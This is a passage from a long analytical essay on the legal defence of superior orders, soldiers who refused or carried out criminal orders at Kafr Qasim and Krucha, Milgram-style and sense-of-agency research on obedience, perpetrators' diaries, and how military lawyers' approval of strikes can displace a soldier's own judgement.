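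Osiel argued that the law should expect more of soldiers than the manifest illegality rule does. That rule covers flagrant atrocities, but soldiers who obey whenever they are in doubt will carry out unlawful orders that are less flagrant. He favoured excusing a soldier only if his mistake about the order's legality was reasonable. A court could then demand more from a colonel who had an afternoon to think than from a private under fire. Osiel did not expect this to ruin discipline, because modern armies already depend more on soldiers' initiative than on unreflective obedience. The main disadvantage is that, outside clear cases such as shooting prisoners, a soldier can't know in advance which mistakes a court will find reasonable.

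### Reason and revulsion

People who agree on the manifest illegality rule may mean different things by it. Bassok argues that courts and scholars have failed to distinguish two ways of recognising a manifestly unlawful order. On the reason-based test, a soldier considers, however briefly, whether the order is lawful and concludes that it clearly isn't. On the emotion-based test, he recognises that it is unlawful without reasoning, because it revolts him. Under either test, a court considers what a reasonable soldier would have recognised in the circumstances, so a defendant cannot escape liability by showing that he was unusually callous.

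In Bassok's example, a major orders his driver to exceed the speed limit by ten miles an hour to get back to base in time for a routine activity. The driver has no doubt that this is illegal, so on the reason-based test the order is manifestly illegal and he should refuse it. But the order wouldn't revolt anyone, so on the emotion-based test he should obey it.

The example clearly distinguishes the tests, but it makes the reason-based test seem too demanding for an army. If every obvious breach of the law ends the duty to obey, the driver has to defy a major over a traffic rule. Judges in war crimes trials have rarely had to consider this problem, because the orders they dealt with were usually both obviously illegal and horrible.

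The emotion-based test has a different problem, which is that soldiers often feel revulsion at lawful acts or none at unlawful ones. Bassok recalls stories that the philosopher Michael Walzer collected from war memoirs, in which a soldier has an enemy in his sights, notices that the man is taking a bath or smoking a cigarette, and finds that he cannot shoot, although the law allows it. Feeling no revulsion at an unlawful order is more dangerous. In the Nuremberg judges' thought experiment about killing everyone with grey eyes, years of propaganda had left the soldiers without revulsion. A court could still convict them by the standard of a reasonable soldier, but only after the killings.

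Bassok takes the black flag passage as the classic statement of the emotion-based test. But it also requires a "flagrant and manifest breach of the law", and a soldier needs some idea of the law to recognise one. The judges probably expected a soldier to recognise an atrocity as illegal and be revolted by it at the same time. Bassok's distinction is more convincing as a description of how soldiers come to refuse than of two rules that courts have knowingly chosen between. The distinction matters when military lawyers have approved an order, since the soldier then has little reason to think it clearly illegal and his revulsion may be his only reason to refuse.

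### The curfew order at Kafr Qasim

Major Shmuel Melinki, who commanded the border police battalion, ordered his officers to kill anyone who broke a curfew starting unusually early that same day. The order covered eight villages, and a massacre took place in one, Kafr Qasim. Bassok counts 43 dead there. Other counts go up to 49, partly because some include the unborn child of a woman who was killed.

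Several officers had changed the order before the curfew began. Two other men passed it on to their subordinates but did not carry it out. Sergeant Lampert, the senior commander at the small village of Kafr Bara, met a fourteen-year-old boy coming home with his sheep and an old man with a wagon, and let both pass. The court found that he had acted on his human feelings against the order, rather than using any discretion it allowed him.

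Captain Levi, who commanded the company at Jaljulia, told his soldiers about the order and encouraged them to disobey it, but someone there was still wounded by gunfire. Levi testified that the order had seemed "OK and logical" in the briefing room, and that it became hard for him "when I saw it with my eyes". He thought perhaps he was sentimental. Bassok takes the testimony of both men as evidence that seeing people directly can break through the detachment that makes massacres possible.

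One of the judges disagreed with his colleagues about why the other villages escaped. He attributed it to circumstances such as better roads and more obedient inhabitants, and thought the soldiers there had no purer consciences than those at Kafr Qasim. Both explanations may be partly right. Levi's account is easier to believe because he admitted that he had found the order reasonable when he first heard it. But Lampert had to deal with a boy and an old man, so his testimony can't show what he would have done if a truckload of men had come down the road in the dark.

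### Three answers to one order at Krucha

In October 1941 a regular German army battalion was guarding the area behind the front in occupied Belarus. Around 7 October its commander, Major Alfred Commichau, ordered his three company commanders to kill all the Jews in their areas. *Ordinary Soldiers* (Frey, Beorn and colleagues, 2014), a case study for training American officers, reconstructs what followed, largely from the records of a postwar German trial.

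Lieutenant Hermann Kuhls, a member of the SS and an outspoken antisemite, started the shootings immediately. Lieutenant Josef Sibille, a 47-year-old veteran of the First World War who belonged to the Nazi Party, spent a sleepless night and then refused. In a letter after the war, he said he had told Commichau by telephone that his company would not shoot any Jews unless it caught them with partisans. Commichau asked when Sibille would be hard for once, and Sibille answered, "In this case, never."

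Captain Friedrich Nöll, whose company was based in the village of Krucha, at first ignored the order. When it came again in writing, he asked for volunteers, and nobody stepped forward. He then told his first sergeant, Emil Zimber, to carry it out, and retreated to his office. Zimber read the order to a platoon. The men were indignant, and he told them that orders were orders. Under his supervision they shot 114 people in a wood about 200 metres from the village. At least three men asked Zimber to release them from the shooting, and he did, though two of them first had to take part in a volley. Those two said they did not aim.

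A court in Darmstadt convicted Nöll and Zimber in March 1956 as accessories to the killing of at least 15 people, and sentenced Nöll to three years and Zimber to two. It applied the German Military Penal Code, which had been in force throughout the war. Under Article 47 of the code, a soldier who knew that an order was meant to bring about a crime was guilty if he obeyed it. The judges had good evidence that Nöll knew. He had asked for the order in writing, hoping that none would come, and he admitted that he had known since the First World War that a soldier may refuse a criminal order. He also had two or three days to think about it, and the written order set no deadline. The court held it against Nöll in sentencing that he had pushed the task on to a subordinate.

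The court set a surprisingly high bar for calling an order obviously illegal. It accepted that Commichau might have meant the killings as a reprisal, to deter villagers from helping partisans, and that the law of 1941 did not forbid every reprisal killing of innocent people. It held that the order was obviously illegal because it covered a whole group defined by race, including the children. On that reasoning, a soldier told to shoot a dozen adult hostages might have had a defence. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 have since banned reprisals against civilians in enemy hands. Frey and colleagues point out that many judges of the Nazi period were still serving after the war, and that 81 percent of the judges in Bavaria in 1949 were former Nazis.

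Sibille seems to have suffered nothing worse than a reputation among his fellow officers for being soft. This was fairly typical. Frey and colleagues cite an analysis of 85 documented cases in which German soldiers, SS men or policemen refused to shoot Jews or Soviet prisoners. In 49 of them the man suffered no consequences, and most of the others led to a reprimand or a transfer. Only one man, Lieutenant Nikolaus Hornig, went to prison. He had also told his troops that the order was illegal, and an SS and police court convicted him of undermining their fighting spirit. Documented cases are not a random sample, and a soldier in 1941 did not have these figures, but they make it hard to argue that refusal generally meant death.

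Krucha also complicates the idea that a soldier refuses because of what he sees. Sibille refused over the telephone, after thinking about the order overnight. Zimber's men had their victims in front of them and many were disgusted, yet most of them fired. Their superiors had tried to prepare them for such feelings. Two weeks earlier, the area's commanding general had held a conference on fighting partisans. His report went to every company and praised the soldier who fights mercilessly "with complete disregard for any personal surge of emotion". A soldier who accepted that advice would treat his revulsion as a weakness to overcome, when under the black flag test it should have warned him that the order was unlawful.

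### Unlawful orders that a soldier may obey

Many unlawful orders are not obviously unlawful. Suppose an officer orders a gunner to shell a house he describes as an enemy headquarters. The headquarters moved out yesterday, a family has moved in, and the officer could easily have found this out but didn't check. The attack violates the duty to take precautions, but the gunner has no way of knowing that, and no court applying the manifest illegality rule would convict him. The same is true of most attacks that break the rule of proportionality, since a subordinate rarely knows both the expected harm to civilians and the expected military advantage. Under the manifest illegality rule, he has to judge the order for himself only in extreme cases, such as an order to shoot prisoners or people in lifeboats.

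Soldiers and judges have long defended this limit. Sir Graham Bower, a former British naval commander, argued in 1915 that subordinates usually know too little to judge an order, and that an order that looks illegal may be a justified reprisal. In 1827 Justice Joseph Story of the US Supreme Court warned that hesitation could lead to disaster, and that officers who feared being sued for obeying would first demand to see confidential information. Another reason is fairness to the soldier, who without the defence risks a court-martial if he refuses and a war crimes trial if he obeys, and who may have only seconds to decide.

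These are good reasons to excuse the gunner, but they are much weaker when the subordinate has time and information. The Darmstadt judges pointed out that Nöll could have ridden to battalion headquarters to argue, and he could have done the same if the order had been less blatant. The military case therefore supports leniency towards people who could not have known better more clearly than it supports excusing everyone who obeys an order short of an atrocity. Osiel proposed a similar leniency.

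How blatantly illegal an order looks also depends on what a soldier is used to, and soldiers are least likely to notice a criminal order when their comrades are already carrying out similar ones. In 1902 the British army executed Breaker Morant, an officer in an Australian-dominated unit in South Africa, for killing Boer prisoners. Morant had pleaded that he was following orders to take no prisoners. Lippman reports that, according to some commentators, other British units routinely shot prisoners without punishment. If so, Morant's orders were still illegal, but they would not have stood out.

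The law can allow a soldier to refuse an order even when it does not require him to. Frey and colleagues mention a German officer who declined to work on a software project that the United States could have used in the Iraq war. A German court upheld his refusal. They say it did so because it considered the war illegal, but the judgment also relied on his freedom of conscience. American soldiers have less freedom to refuse. Their law presumes that orders are lawful, so a soldier who has doubts should ask his superior to clarify the order and, if he still believes it is illegal, report it to a higher command or a military lawyer. In a doubtful case, obeying is safer for him, because a court-martial can punish him for refusing an order that turns out to be lawful, while he will usually have a defence if he obeys one that turns out to be illegal.

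## What acting under orders does to a person's sense of responsibility

The law of superior orders assumes that a soldier can recognise a criminal order and refuse it. Between August 1961 and May 1962, Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, tested how many ordinary people would keep hurting a stranger because a man in authority told them to.

### Milgram's experiments

Milgram recruited members of the public for what he said was a study of learning. Each participant acted as a "teacher" and read out pairs of words, then punished a "learner" for mistakes by pressing switches on a shock generator. The switches rose from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter used one of four set replies, which ranged from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on".

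In the baseline version of Milgram's experiment, participants couldn't see the learner but heard him cry out in the next room. Twenty-five of the 40 went on to the 450-volt shock, about 500 times the proportion that psychiatrists had predicted after reading the plan of the experiment. But Milgram ran 23 versions, and obedience varied widely between them. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the 21 versions in which obeying meant going on to 450 volts, and found that 323 of 740 participants (43.6 percent) had done so.

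| Version | Participants who went on to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, crying out (baseline) | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and gives a phone number | 9 of 40 |
| Participant reads the questions while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Participant chooses the voltage himself | 1 of 40 |

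In Milgram's obedience experiments, participants obeyed less when the learner was closer and when the experimenter was further away. They obeyed most when they only read out the questions and someone else gave the shocks. That version most resembles a military team in which one person finds the target and another fires, yet none of the ten textbooks that Haslam and colleagues checked mentioned it. That version tested a single group of 40 people, so the obedience rate could easily have come out lower.

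The last row of the table shows that almost nobody went to the end without being told to, which makes it hard to argue that the participants enjoyed hurting people. The instructions also had to be consistent. When two experimenters disagreed about whether to go on, only 4 of 20 participants continued to 450 volts.

Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his four scripted replies, so some participants faced more pressure than Milgram's published account suggests. Many participants also seem to have doubted the experimenter's account of the study. Anyone who thought the shocks were fake had little reason to stop, so the published obedience rates may overstate how many people would knowingly hurt a stranger.

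### Why the participants obeyed

Milgram explained the results of his obedience experiments by a change in how people see themselves. They stop seeing themselves as directing their own behaviour and start seeing themselves as carrying out the wishes of an authority, and they don't feel fully responsible for what they do. Milgram called this the agentic state. A soldier who regards a killing as the act of whoever ordered it is in a very similar state.

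Milgram's own data give this explanation only limited support. He asked participants afterwards to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between themselves, the experimenter and the learner. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports that those who had obeyed to the end gave the experimenter only slightly more responsibility than they gave themselves. People in an agentic state should have given him most of it. Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend Milgram's explanation, reply that the participants had had time to reflect and blame themselves by then, and may have felt differently while pressing the switches. They may be right, but then the ratings can't confirm the theory either.

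The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that participants in Milgram's experiments were "engaged followers" who continued because they believed in science and identified with the experimenter who represented it. They point out that the experimenter's polite requests usually worked, but participants always refused when he gave his one outright command, telling them they had no other choice. If participants had become instruments of someone else's will, they argue, the command should have worked best. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that a request from an authority can feel like an order, and that the command failed because it contradicted an earlier promise that participants could leave.

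Haslam and Reicher also asked people to read descriptions of the versions of Milgram's experiment and estimate how far participants would have identified with the experimenter or the learner. Obedience was higher in the versions where readers expected more identification with the experimenter. But Grzyb and Dolinski point out that nearly two thirds of participants obeyed in one of the best-known versions, where experts thought they would identify more with the learner. In a later experiment, participants also obeyed just as much when researchers presented the study as commercial market research, which few people would consider a noble cause. Grzyb and Dolinski are less convincing when they treat the participants' distress as evidence against Haslam and Reicher, because someone can believe in a cause and still be upset by what it requires.

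Another explanation is that participants wanted to stop but dreaded defying the experimenter to his face. Milgram noted that they were afraid of seeming arrogant or rude. In the versions where participants could stop without confronting the experimenter, an average of 11 percent continued to the end, compared with 55 percent where stopping meant a confrontation.

These explanations imply different things about automatons. Milgram's explanation implies that the participants partly disowned what they were doing, while Haslam and Reicher's implies that they had decided the experiment was worth the learner's pain. Participants who feared making a scene had judged the shocks to be wrong but found it too hard to act on that judgement. Each explanation could be true of some participants.

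Grzyb and Dolinski tried to make participants feel more responsible by having them teach the learner for eight minutes before testing him. Their experiment, with 80 people in Poland, stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. Of those who had taught the learner, 77.5 percent went to 150 volts, compared with 90 percent of those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experimenter had to prompt the first group more often. At best, the experiment shows that a brief working relationship with the victim makes people hesitate, though most still obeyed.

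### Measuring the sense of agency

People who have hurt someone on orders have a motive to say they didn't feel responsible. The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar therefore looked for a way to measure the sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's actions and their effects, without asking people about it. She used an effect called temporal binding. When a person voluntarily presses a key and hears a tone a fraction of a second later, the gap seems shorter than when something else, such as a magnetic pulse to the brain, makes the finger move. Researchers treat a shorter estimate of the gap as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

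*Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016) applied this measure to people following orders. Pairs of volunteers took turns as agent and victim. In one condition, the agent freely chose on each trial whether to harm the victim for a small payment, either by taking money from her or by giving her a painful electric shock. In the other, an experimenter stood beside the agent and told her what to do. A tone followed each key press, and the agent estimated the delay in milliseconds.

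Orders made the delay seem longer. In the second experiment, which used shocks, the average estimate was 367 milliseconds when agents chose freely and 426 when they followed orders. The standardised effect size was 0.63, conventionally considered medium. The brain's electrical response to the tone was also weaker under orders, which suggests that people processed the results of their actions less fully.

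Caspar calls this the "coercion effect", but nobody in her laboratory faced a threat, since threatening volunteers would be unethical. Her participants could have refused and almost never did, so the experiments don't show how obeying at gunpoint affects a person's sense of responsibility.

*Only giving orders?*, a later study by the same group, also measured the sense of agency in people giving orders and found it weaker than in agents who chose freely. If the result holds outside the laboratory, a soldier and his commander may both feel less like the author of an act than a person acting alone would, so an order does not simply transfer that feeling from the soldier to the commander.

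### Cadets, privates and officers

Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, compared 39 civilian students with 38 first-year officer cadets at the Royal Military Academy of Belgium, all of them men. The civilians showed the usual effect of orders, giving longer estimates when obeying than when choosing freely (effect size 0.61). The cadets gave similar estimates in both conditions because their estimates were already longer than the civilians' when they chose freely. It made no difference whether a uniformed captain or a civilian scientist gave the orders.

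A second study compared 28 junior cadets, 27 privates and 30 senior cadets who had trained for about five years and become lieutenants. The junior cadets and privates again showed no difference between choosing and obeying. The senior cadets, like civilians, showed a clear difference (effect size 0.60). Caspar and colleagues suggest that life as a subordinate weakens the sense of agency, and that training officers to answer for their decisions restores it.

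Caspar's team compared different people at one moment and did not follow anyone through training, so their research can't establish that training caused the difference between groups. Training is an especially doubtful explanation for the first-year cadets in the first study, because the team tested them at the very beginning of their course, when military life had had little time to change them. The researchers found no personality trait that explained the difference, but one they didn't measure might. Privates and senior cadets also differed in education, since the seniors had master's degrees and privates needed only an elementary school certificate.

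Even if officer training does what Caspar's team hopes, it may not help officers when they are following orders, which is when it is most needed. The seniors had a stronger sense of agency than the privates when they chose freely, but the three groups' time estimates did not differ reliably under orders. Only the brain response to the tone remained strong in the seniors when they obeyed. So an officer might process the consequences of an order more fully than a private does without feeling any more like the author of the act.

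The effect of orders also varies from person to person. In *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* (2021), Caspar, Beyer and colleagues scanned people's brains and found that those with more activity in one region of the frontal lobe kept a stronger sense of agency under orders.

### What the time estimates show

The basic effect appeared again in an independent test. In *Obedience induces agentic shifts*, Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on financial harm with several changes. Participants were only ever agents, because in Caspar's original design an agent who had just been the victim might take money out of revenge. Half of them started with orders and half with free choice, and recorded instructions replaced the experimenter. The estimates still rose under orders, from 348 milliseconds to 370. This rise was much smaller than in Caspar's experiment with shocks,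 though the participants were working online, where conditions are harder to control. Akyüz and colleagues also didn't check whether participants believed that the other player was real.

In both laboratories, orders lengthened the estimates whether or not the action hurt anyone. An order to leave the victim alone had much the same effect as an order to harm her. The measure therefore seems to reflect the fact that someone else chose the key, and it can't show whether a person is disowning a cruel act or a harmless one. A soldier could feel less in control of his movements and still believe he is to blame for a death.

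Researchers also disagree about whether temporal binding tracks the sense of agency at all. *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies*, a 2025 paper, notes that recent work treats it as at most an indirect sign. In a 2026 virtual-reality experiment, *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, people judged the two longer delays to be shorter when they had *not* acted voluntarily, the reverse of the usual result. The researchers took this to mean that their participants had no implicit sense of agency, but an equally good explanation is that the measure failed. The data can't show which explanation is right, and this is a weakness of the method.

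### How killing becomes acceptable

Participants in these experiments spent an hour or two in a laboratory, whereas men in killing units followed orders for months. *Crimes of Obedience* (1989), by the social psychologist Herbert Kelman and the sociologist V. Lee Hamilton, takes the My Lai massacre as its main case and describes three conditions that weaken people's ordinary moral resistance to violence. Authorisation occurs when a legitimate superior orders or openly tolerates an atrocity, so his subordinates feel that the moral question is already settled. Routinisation breaks the killing into repeated tasks, so each person concentrates on doing his own task properly. Dehumanisation places the victims outside the group of people to whom moral rules apply.

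Milgram's experiments involved strong authorisation and some routine, in that each shock was only slightly stronger than the last. There was little dehumanisation, because the learner appeared to be another volunteer who had answered the same advertisement. Most participants in the baseline version still obeyed, which suggests that dehumanisation makes obedience easier but isn't always necessary.

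The political theorist Hannah Arendt gave the best-known account of a perpetrator who did not think. She reported on the 1961 trial in Jerusalem of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, and concluded that he "never realized what he was doing". In *Distortions of Normativity*, Pauer-Studer and Velleman (2010) explain that she meant not only that he lacked sympathy for his victims, but also that he misunderstood his own situation because he could not see it from anyone else's point of view. He complained at length to his Israeli interrogator, a German Jew, about his failure to win promotion in the SS, and seemed to expect sympathy.

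Historians have challenged Arendt's portrait of Eichmann. In his 2004 biography, David Cesarani disputed that Eichmann was a colourless bureaucrat and emphasised his ideological commitment. Bettina Stangneth later used his writings and recorded conversations from his years in Argentina to argue that he was a convinced antisemite who pretended in court to be a harmless official. If they are right, Eichmann had judged the murder of the Jews and approved of it. Even the evidence Arendt reported doesn't suggest an empty mind. Eichmann told the court that he had lived by Kant's moral philosophy, quoted its central principle fairly accurately, and was proud that he had refused to make exceptions for Jews with influential friends.

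A defendant on trial for his life is an unreliable witness to what he had been thinking, so Pauer-Studer and Velleman examined what three less senior men wrote at the time.

Johann Paul Kremer, a 58-year-old professor of anatomy, served as a doctor at Auschwitz for three months in 1942 and attended 14 gassings that killed more than 10,000 people. He did not believe in Nazi racial science, and in his diary he mocked the idea of an "Aryan" or "Jewish" science. After his first gassing he wrote that Dante's Inferno seemed almost a comedy by comparison. He nevertheless chose starving prisoners whose organs he wanted to study, questioned them on the dissecting table about their weight, and waited while an orderly killed them. After the war he stressed that he had never given a lethal injection himself. Pauer-Studer and Velleman conclude that he judged his behaviour by the standards of a medical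 researcher and thought he had done nothing wrong by those standards.

Felix Landau, who had volunteered for a unit that carried out mass shootings near Lvov in 1941, wrote that he had "little inclination to shoot defenceless people", and wondered what his victims were thinking as they dug their graves. He recorded the shootings among his other chores, and was pleased that everyone admired his work. His diary is a clear example of routinisation. Pauer-Studer and Velleman say that he did not dehumanise Jews, but this is too generous, because his sentence about defenceless people continues "even if they are only Jews".

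Karl Kretschmer, a pharmacist who joined a killing unit in 1942, had the most doubts but also justified the killings most strongly. He wrote to his wife that he could not say no to the shootings, but also that Germany was fighting a Jewish war for its survival. He thought his horror at the sight of the dead was a weakness that practice would cure, and he assured his family that he was "not shooting immoderately". Arendt thought Himmler had encouraged this response by teaching the killers to pity themselves for what they had to see while doing their duty. The general whose report reached the companies around Krucha had given his troops similar advice.

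Pauer-Studer and Velleman argue that these men still made moral judgements, but applied familiar ideas such as duty, moderation and professional standards to a false picture of what they were doing. Three men can't represent all perpetrators, and Kretschmer was writing to a family whose good opinion he wanted. Still, his attempt to justify himself to them suggests that he felt a need for justification.

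### Which automaton the evidence supports

The diaries and letters are strong evidence that men who kill on orders sometimes do make judgements. The distress of laboratory participants who gave shocks supports this too, because people who had made no judgement about a shock would have no reason to be distressed by giving it. But perpetrators often fail to judge the particular killing as a killing. Instead, Kremer assessed his specimens, Landau assessed his efficiency and Kretschmer assessed his moderation.

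The evidence also does not show that people under orders are generally unable to refuse. More than half of the participants in the 21 combined versions of Milgram's experiment stopped before the end. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (2025), Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues told 53 Belgian officer cadets and 56 civilians that they did not have to obey orders to shock someone. Every cadet refused at least once, and six refused more than 90 percent of the time. The cadets disobeyed less than the civilians overall, but that included orders *not* to give a shock, which five civilians and no cadets often disobeyed. Permission to refuse probably mattered a good deal, because people in pilot studies without it had never disobeyed. Refusing also carried no risk for these cadets, but it might for a soldier in a real unit.

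The best-supported meaning of "automaton" is the soldier who regards the act as someone else's, but the evidence supports only a weaker version of this idea. Orders seem to reduce the sense of agency modestly, and Milgram's obedient participants assigned the experimenter somewhat more than half of the responsibility they divided between him and themselves. It is unclear how much this matters for refusal. Among the cadets in the 2025 study, those with a stronger sense of agency on the time measure refused more often, yet the same measure suggested that people felt less agency when they disobeyed than when they obeyed. Tricoche and colleagues found only weak statistical support for the second result, and it may disappear in a larger sample.

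Feeling less like the author of an act does not by itself excuse anyone. Patrick Haggard, who worked with Caspar on the 2016 experiments, told Discover for *Milgram Revisited* that science can clarify how minds work but society must choose its rules through law. Courts have good reason to keep holding people responsible for what they do under orders, since nearly all of them could have stopped. An army that wants its soldiers to refuse criminal orders has more to learn from the 37 of 40 participants who kept reading out questions while someone else gave the shocks. They were as free to leave as everyone else, but their job made it easy to stay.

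## How legal approval can replace the soldier's own judgement

An American or Israeli pilot who receives an order to bomb a house can usually assume that a military lawyer has examined the target. Armies introduced such checks largely to prevent atrocities. Bassok argues that the checks can also have the opposite effect, because a soldier who knows that lawyers have cleared an order has less reason to judge it himself.

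### Who approves an attack

Several people settle different questions before a planned air strike. Political leaders and senior commanders issue rules of engagement, which are orders on when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons. These rules must stay within IHL but are often stricter. For example, a patrol may generally shoot at any enemy fighter it finds under IHL, but its rules of engagement may let it shoot only at those who attack it.

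Intelligence officers propose targets and gather evidence about them. If a commander accepts a target, it goes on a target list. Planners keep a separate list of places that nobody may attack, such as hospitals. Specialists choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians it will kill. A lawyer advises the commander on whether the strike complies with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and the commander approves or rejects it. The crew comes at the end of this process and may learn little more than the target's location, the time and the weapon to use.

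American military lawyers took on a larger role after the My Lai massacre of 1968. According to a history of US Army lawyers that Bassok quotes, the Defense Department decided it needed a new way to make soldiers obey the law of war, and gave the Army's legal corps primary responsibility for it. The first Additional Protocol of 1977 requires states that have joined it to make legal advisers available to their commanders. These lawyers also advise on what to teach the troops, but the treaty doesn't require anyone to advise the soldier who receives a particular order.

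American military lawyers advise commanders, who make the decisions. Israel's military lawyers have more power, because army regulations and Supreme Court rulings make their opinions the authoritative interpretation of the law for all military personnel. Their role in air strikes grew gradually. The army consulted them about targeted killings (planned attacks on particular people it suspected of terrorism) only after it had carried out eleven. By the Gaza operations of 2008, 2012 and 2014, lawyers from the army's International Law Department were approving plans and targets in real time.

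Lawyers are most involved in strikes on targets that planners have identified in advance. When a target appears suddenly, a separate team has more freedom to decide, under rules the lawyers helped write. In the 2006 Lebanon war, Israeli forces destroyed some rocket launchers within a minute of detecting them. That left no time for anyone to consider whether the strike was lawful, so the operator had to rely entirely on approval given in advance.

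### What clearance leaves the soldier to judge

Bassok's argument starts from this growth in legal clearance. A soldier who knows that lawyers have cleared an order can reasonably take it to be lawful, since they are the people best qualified to judge. It is then very hard to call the order manifestly unlawful on the reason-based test, because illegality that trained lawyers didn't find can hardly be obvious to an ordinary soldier. Only revulsion could still prompt him to refuse. But revulsion usually depends on seeing the victims, and a soldier who kills from an aircraft or by remote control doesn't see them with his own eyes, so he is less likely to feel it.

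Legal clearance leaves the soldier more room to reason than this suggests, because a lawyer clears an attack as the planners described it. Suppose a lawyer approves a strike on a house where a militia commander is sleeping alone, and the pilot then sees children run inside. The lawyer's opinion doesn't cover the children, and the pilot can work out that he should hold his fire without feeling revulsion. Israel's official position is that pilots may abort a mission in such cases. But Israeli officers told the legal scholars Michael Schmitt and John Merriam that the operations centre often sees the target area better than the pilot does, and that the pilot may rely on the centre's decision unless he notices something himself that raises doubt. Bassok's argument is stronger when nothing has changed and the approved plan is unlawful.

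Legal approval is also unlikely to protect a soldier who takes part in an obvious massacre. In the 1948 trial of the German High Command, American judges at Nuremberg said that nobody needed expert legal advice to see that the orders were criminal. A lawyer's signature on the curfew order at Kafr Qasim would not have made it any less obviously illegal to shoot people coming home from work. The argument therefore matters most for less blatant orders, about which competent lawyers may disagree.

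Bassok adds that legal clearance strengthens the three conditions that Kelman and Hamilton found behind crimes of obedience. The lawyer's approval gives the order a second source of authority. It also adds a step to a routine in which an analyst supplies the information, a lawyer checks the plan, a squadron commander briefs the crew and a pilot fires the missile, so none of them feels responsible for the whole operation. He argues that lawyers also contribute to dehumanisation by supplying technical terms that disguise what the army is doing. The Hebrew term for a targeted killing, *sikul memukad*, means roughly "focused prevention" and doesn't mention killing.

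The point about language is the weakest of these. Armies used euphemisms long before they consulted lawyers, and a former head of the International Law Department publicly objected to this one, calling it "language laundering". Not everyone in the routine stops feeling responsible, either. In War on the Rocks, a military lawyer who advised on American drone strikes describes suffering psychological wounds that people usually associate with soldiers and drone pilots, although the lawyer didn't order the strikes and came under little fire.

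### How often lawyers stop an attack

One objection to Bassok is that lawyers also prevent unlawful attacks, including many that a soldier would not have recognised as unlawful. Bassok accepts that Israel's military lawyers can veto some strikes, and Schmitt and Merriam say they hold a "red card". American lawyers can't veto a strike, but commanders often defer to them. In October 2001 General Tommy Franks, who commanded the American forces in the Afghan war, chose not to bomb a building where his staff believed the Taliban leader Mullah Omar was sheltering. The journalist Seymour Hersh reported that Franks's lawyer had advised against it, though later accounts differ.

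No army appears to publish how many strikes its lawyers have stopped or changed, but one figure on political approval gives some idea of how such checks can work. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's permission for any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times later reported that they asked for permission more than 50 times and received it every time.

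Even an accurate count of rejected strikes would be hard to interpret. If lawyers rejected one strike in a hundred, they might be willing to approve almost anything, or planners might have learned not to propose strikes that the lawyers would reject. To tell which, researchers would need to see how plans changed before they reached the lawyers, and armies keep most of those records secret. The available evidence shows that lawyers sometimes stop attacks, but not whether they prevent more unlawful killing than their approval makes possible.

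Israel's Winograd Commission, which investigated the conduct of the 2006 war, also worried about reliance on lawyers. It warned that extensive legal advice during operations might shift responsibility from elected officials and commanders to their advisers, and lead to worse decisions. Bassok is concerned instead about the people who receive orders.

### The neighbour at the door

Bassok's clearest example of approval overriding a soldier's objection is the Israeli army's "Early Warning Procedure". When soldiers came to arrest a wanted Palestinian, they asked one of his neighbours to go to the house and tell him to come out. The procedure was meant to let bystanders leave and give the suspect a chance to surrender before the soldiers used force. But the suspect might shoot the neighbour, or the neighbour might set off a booby trap on the way to the door.

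The army's lawyers approved the directive, and so did the Attorney General, whose interpretation of the law binds the Israeli government unless a court has ruled otherwise. The army used the procedure hundreds of times over at least three years, until the Supreme Court held it illegal in 2005. The court doubted that a resident could freely refuse a request from armed soldiers. Its president, Aharon Barak, also pointed out that nobody could know in advance whether delivering the warning would be dangerous.

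Suppose a junior officer had objected in 2004 to sending a neighbour to the door, and his superior had told him the army's lawyers had approved it. On the reason-based test he should have obeyed, because every legal authority available to him thought the order lawful. On the emotion-based test he could have refused if risking an innocent man's life to protect soldiers revolted him. In this case his revulsion would have been a better guide to the law than the official legal opinion.

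The example supports Bassok's claim about clearance, but not his claim about sight. These soldiers had the neighbour in front of them, and the army still used the procedure hundreds of times. Some may have refused, but many either felt no revulsion or let the order, the lawyers' approval and their own safety outweigh it. After human rights organisations petitioned the court, judges eventually ended the practice by legal reasoning. The case therefore gives good reason not to leave the question to the army's own lawyers, but little reason to prefer feelings to law.

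### Pilots who relied on other people's checks

Israeli pilots who carried out targeted killings told journalists how little they knew about the people they attacked. One reserve captain said a pilot "obeys an order without knowing the entire data". Another said he didn't know who was in the car he fired at, but knew that the man "wanted to kill us" and that he himself was authorised to shoot. A third pilot said in 2014 that he felt calm when he pressed the button, because he knew how much work others had done to avoid harming innocent people.

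These are only a few pilots, chosen by journalists, and some of those Bassok quotes had publicly refused to fly such missions and wanted to explain why. The calm pilot had not given up all judgement, since he had decided that his colleagues' work deserved his trust. That may be sensible if he knows how carefully they work, but he has still not judged for himself whether to kill the particular person in the car.

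In 2002 the Israeli air force bombed a house in Gaza to kill Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas commander. The bomb also killed fifteen civilians, nine of them children. Dan Halutz, the air force commander, was asked how a pilot feels when he bombs a crowded city. He answered that he felt "a little bump in the airplane's wing". He later wrote that he had meant only the physical sensation, and that a pilot dropping a bomb concentrates on accuracy, not moral questions. He also said pilots were fully confident that decision-makers had struck the right balance between protecting Israelis and sparing civilians.

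That confidence may have been misplaced. Alan Craig, who wrote a book about Israel's military lawyers, argued that the army's offensive spirit had overwhelmed the lawyers' own culture in the Shehadeh case, and that they became its instrument. If he is right, the pilots relied on lawyers who no longer checked the army independently.

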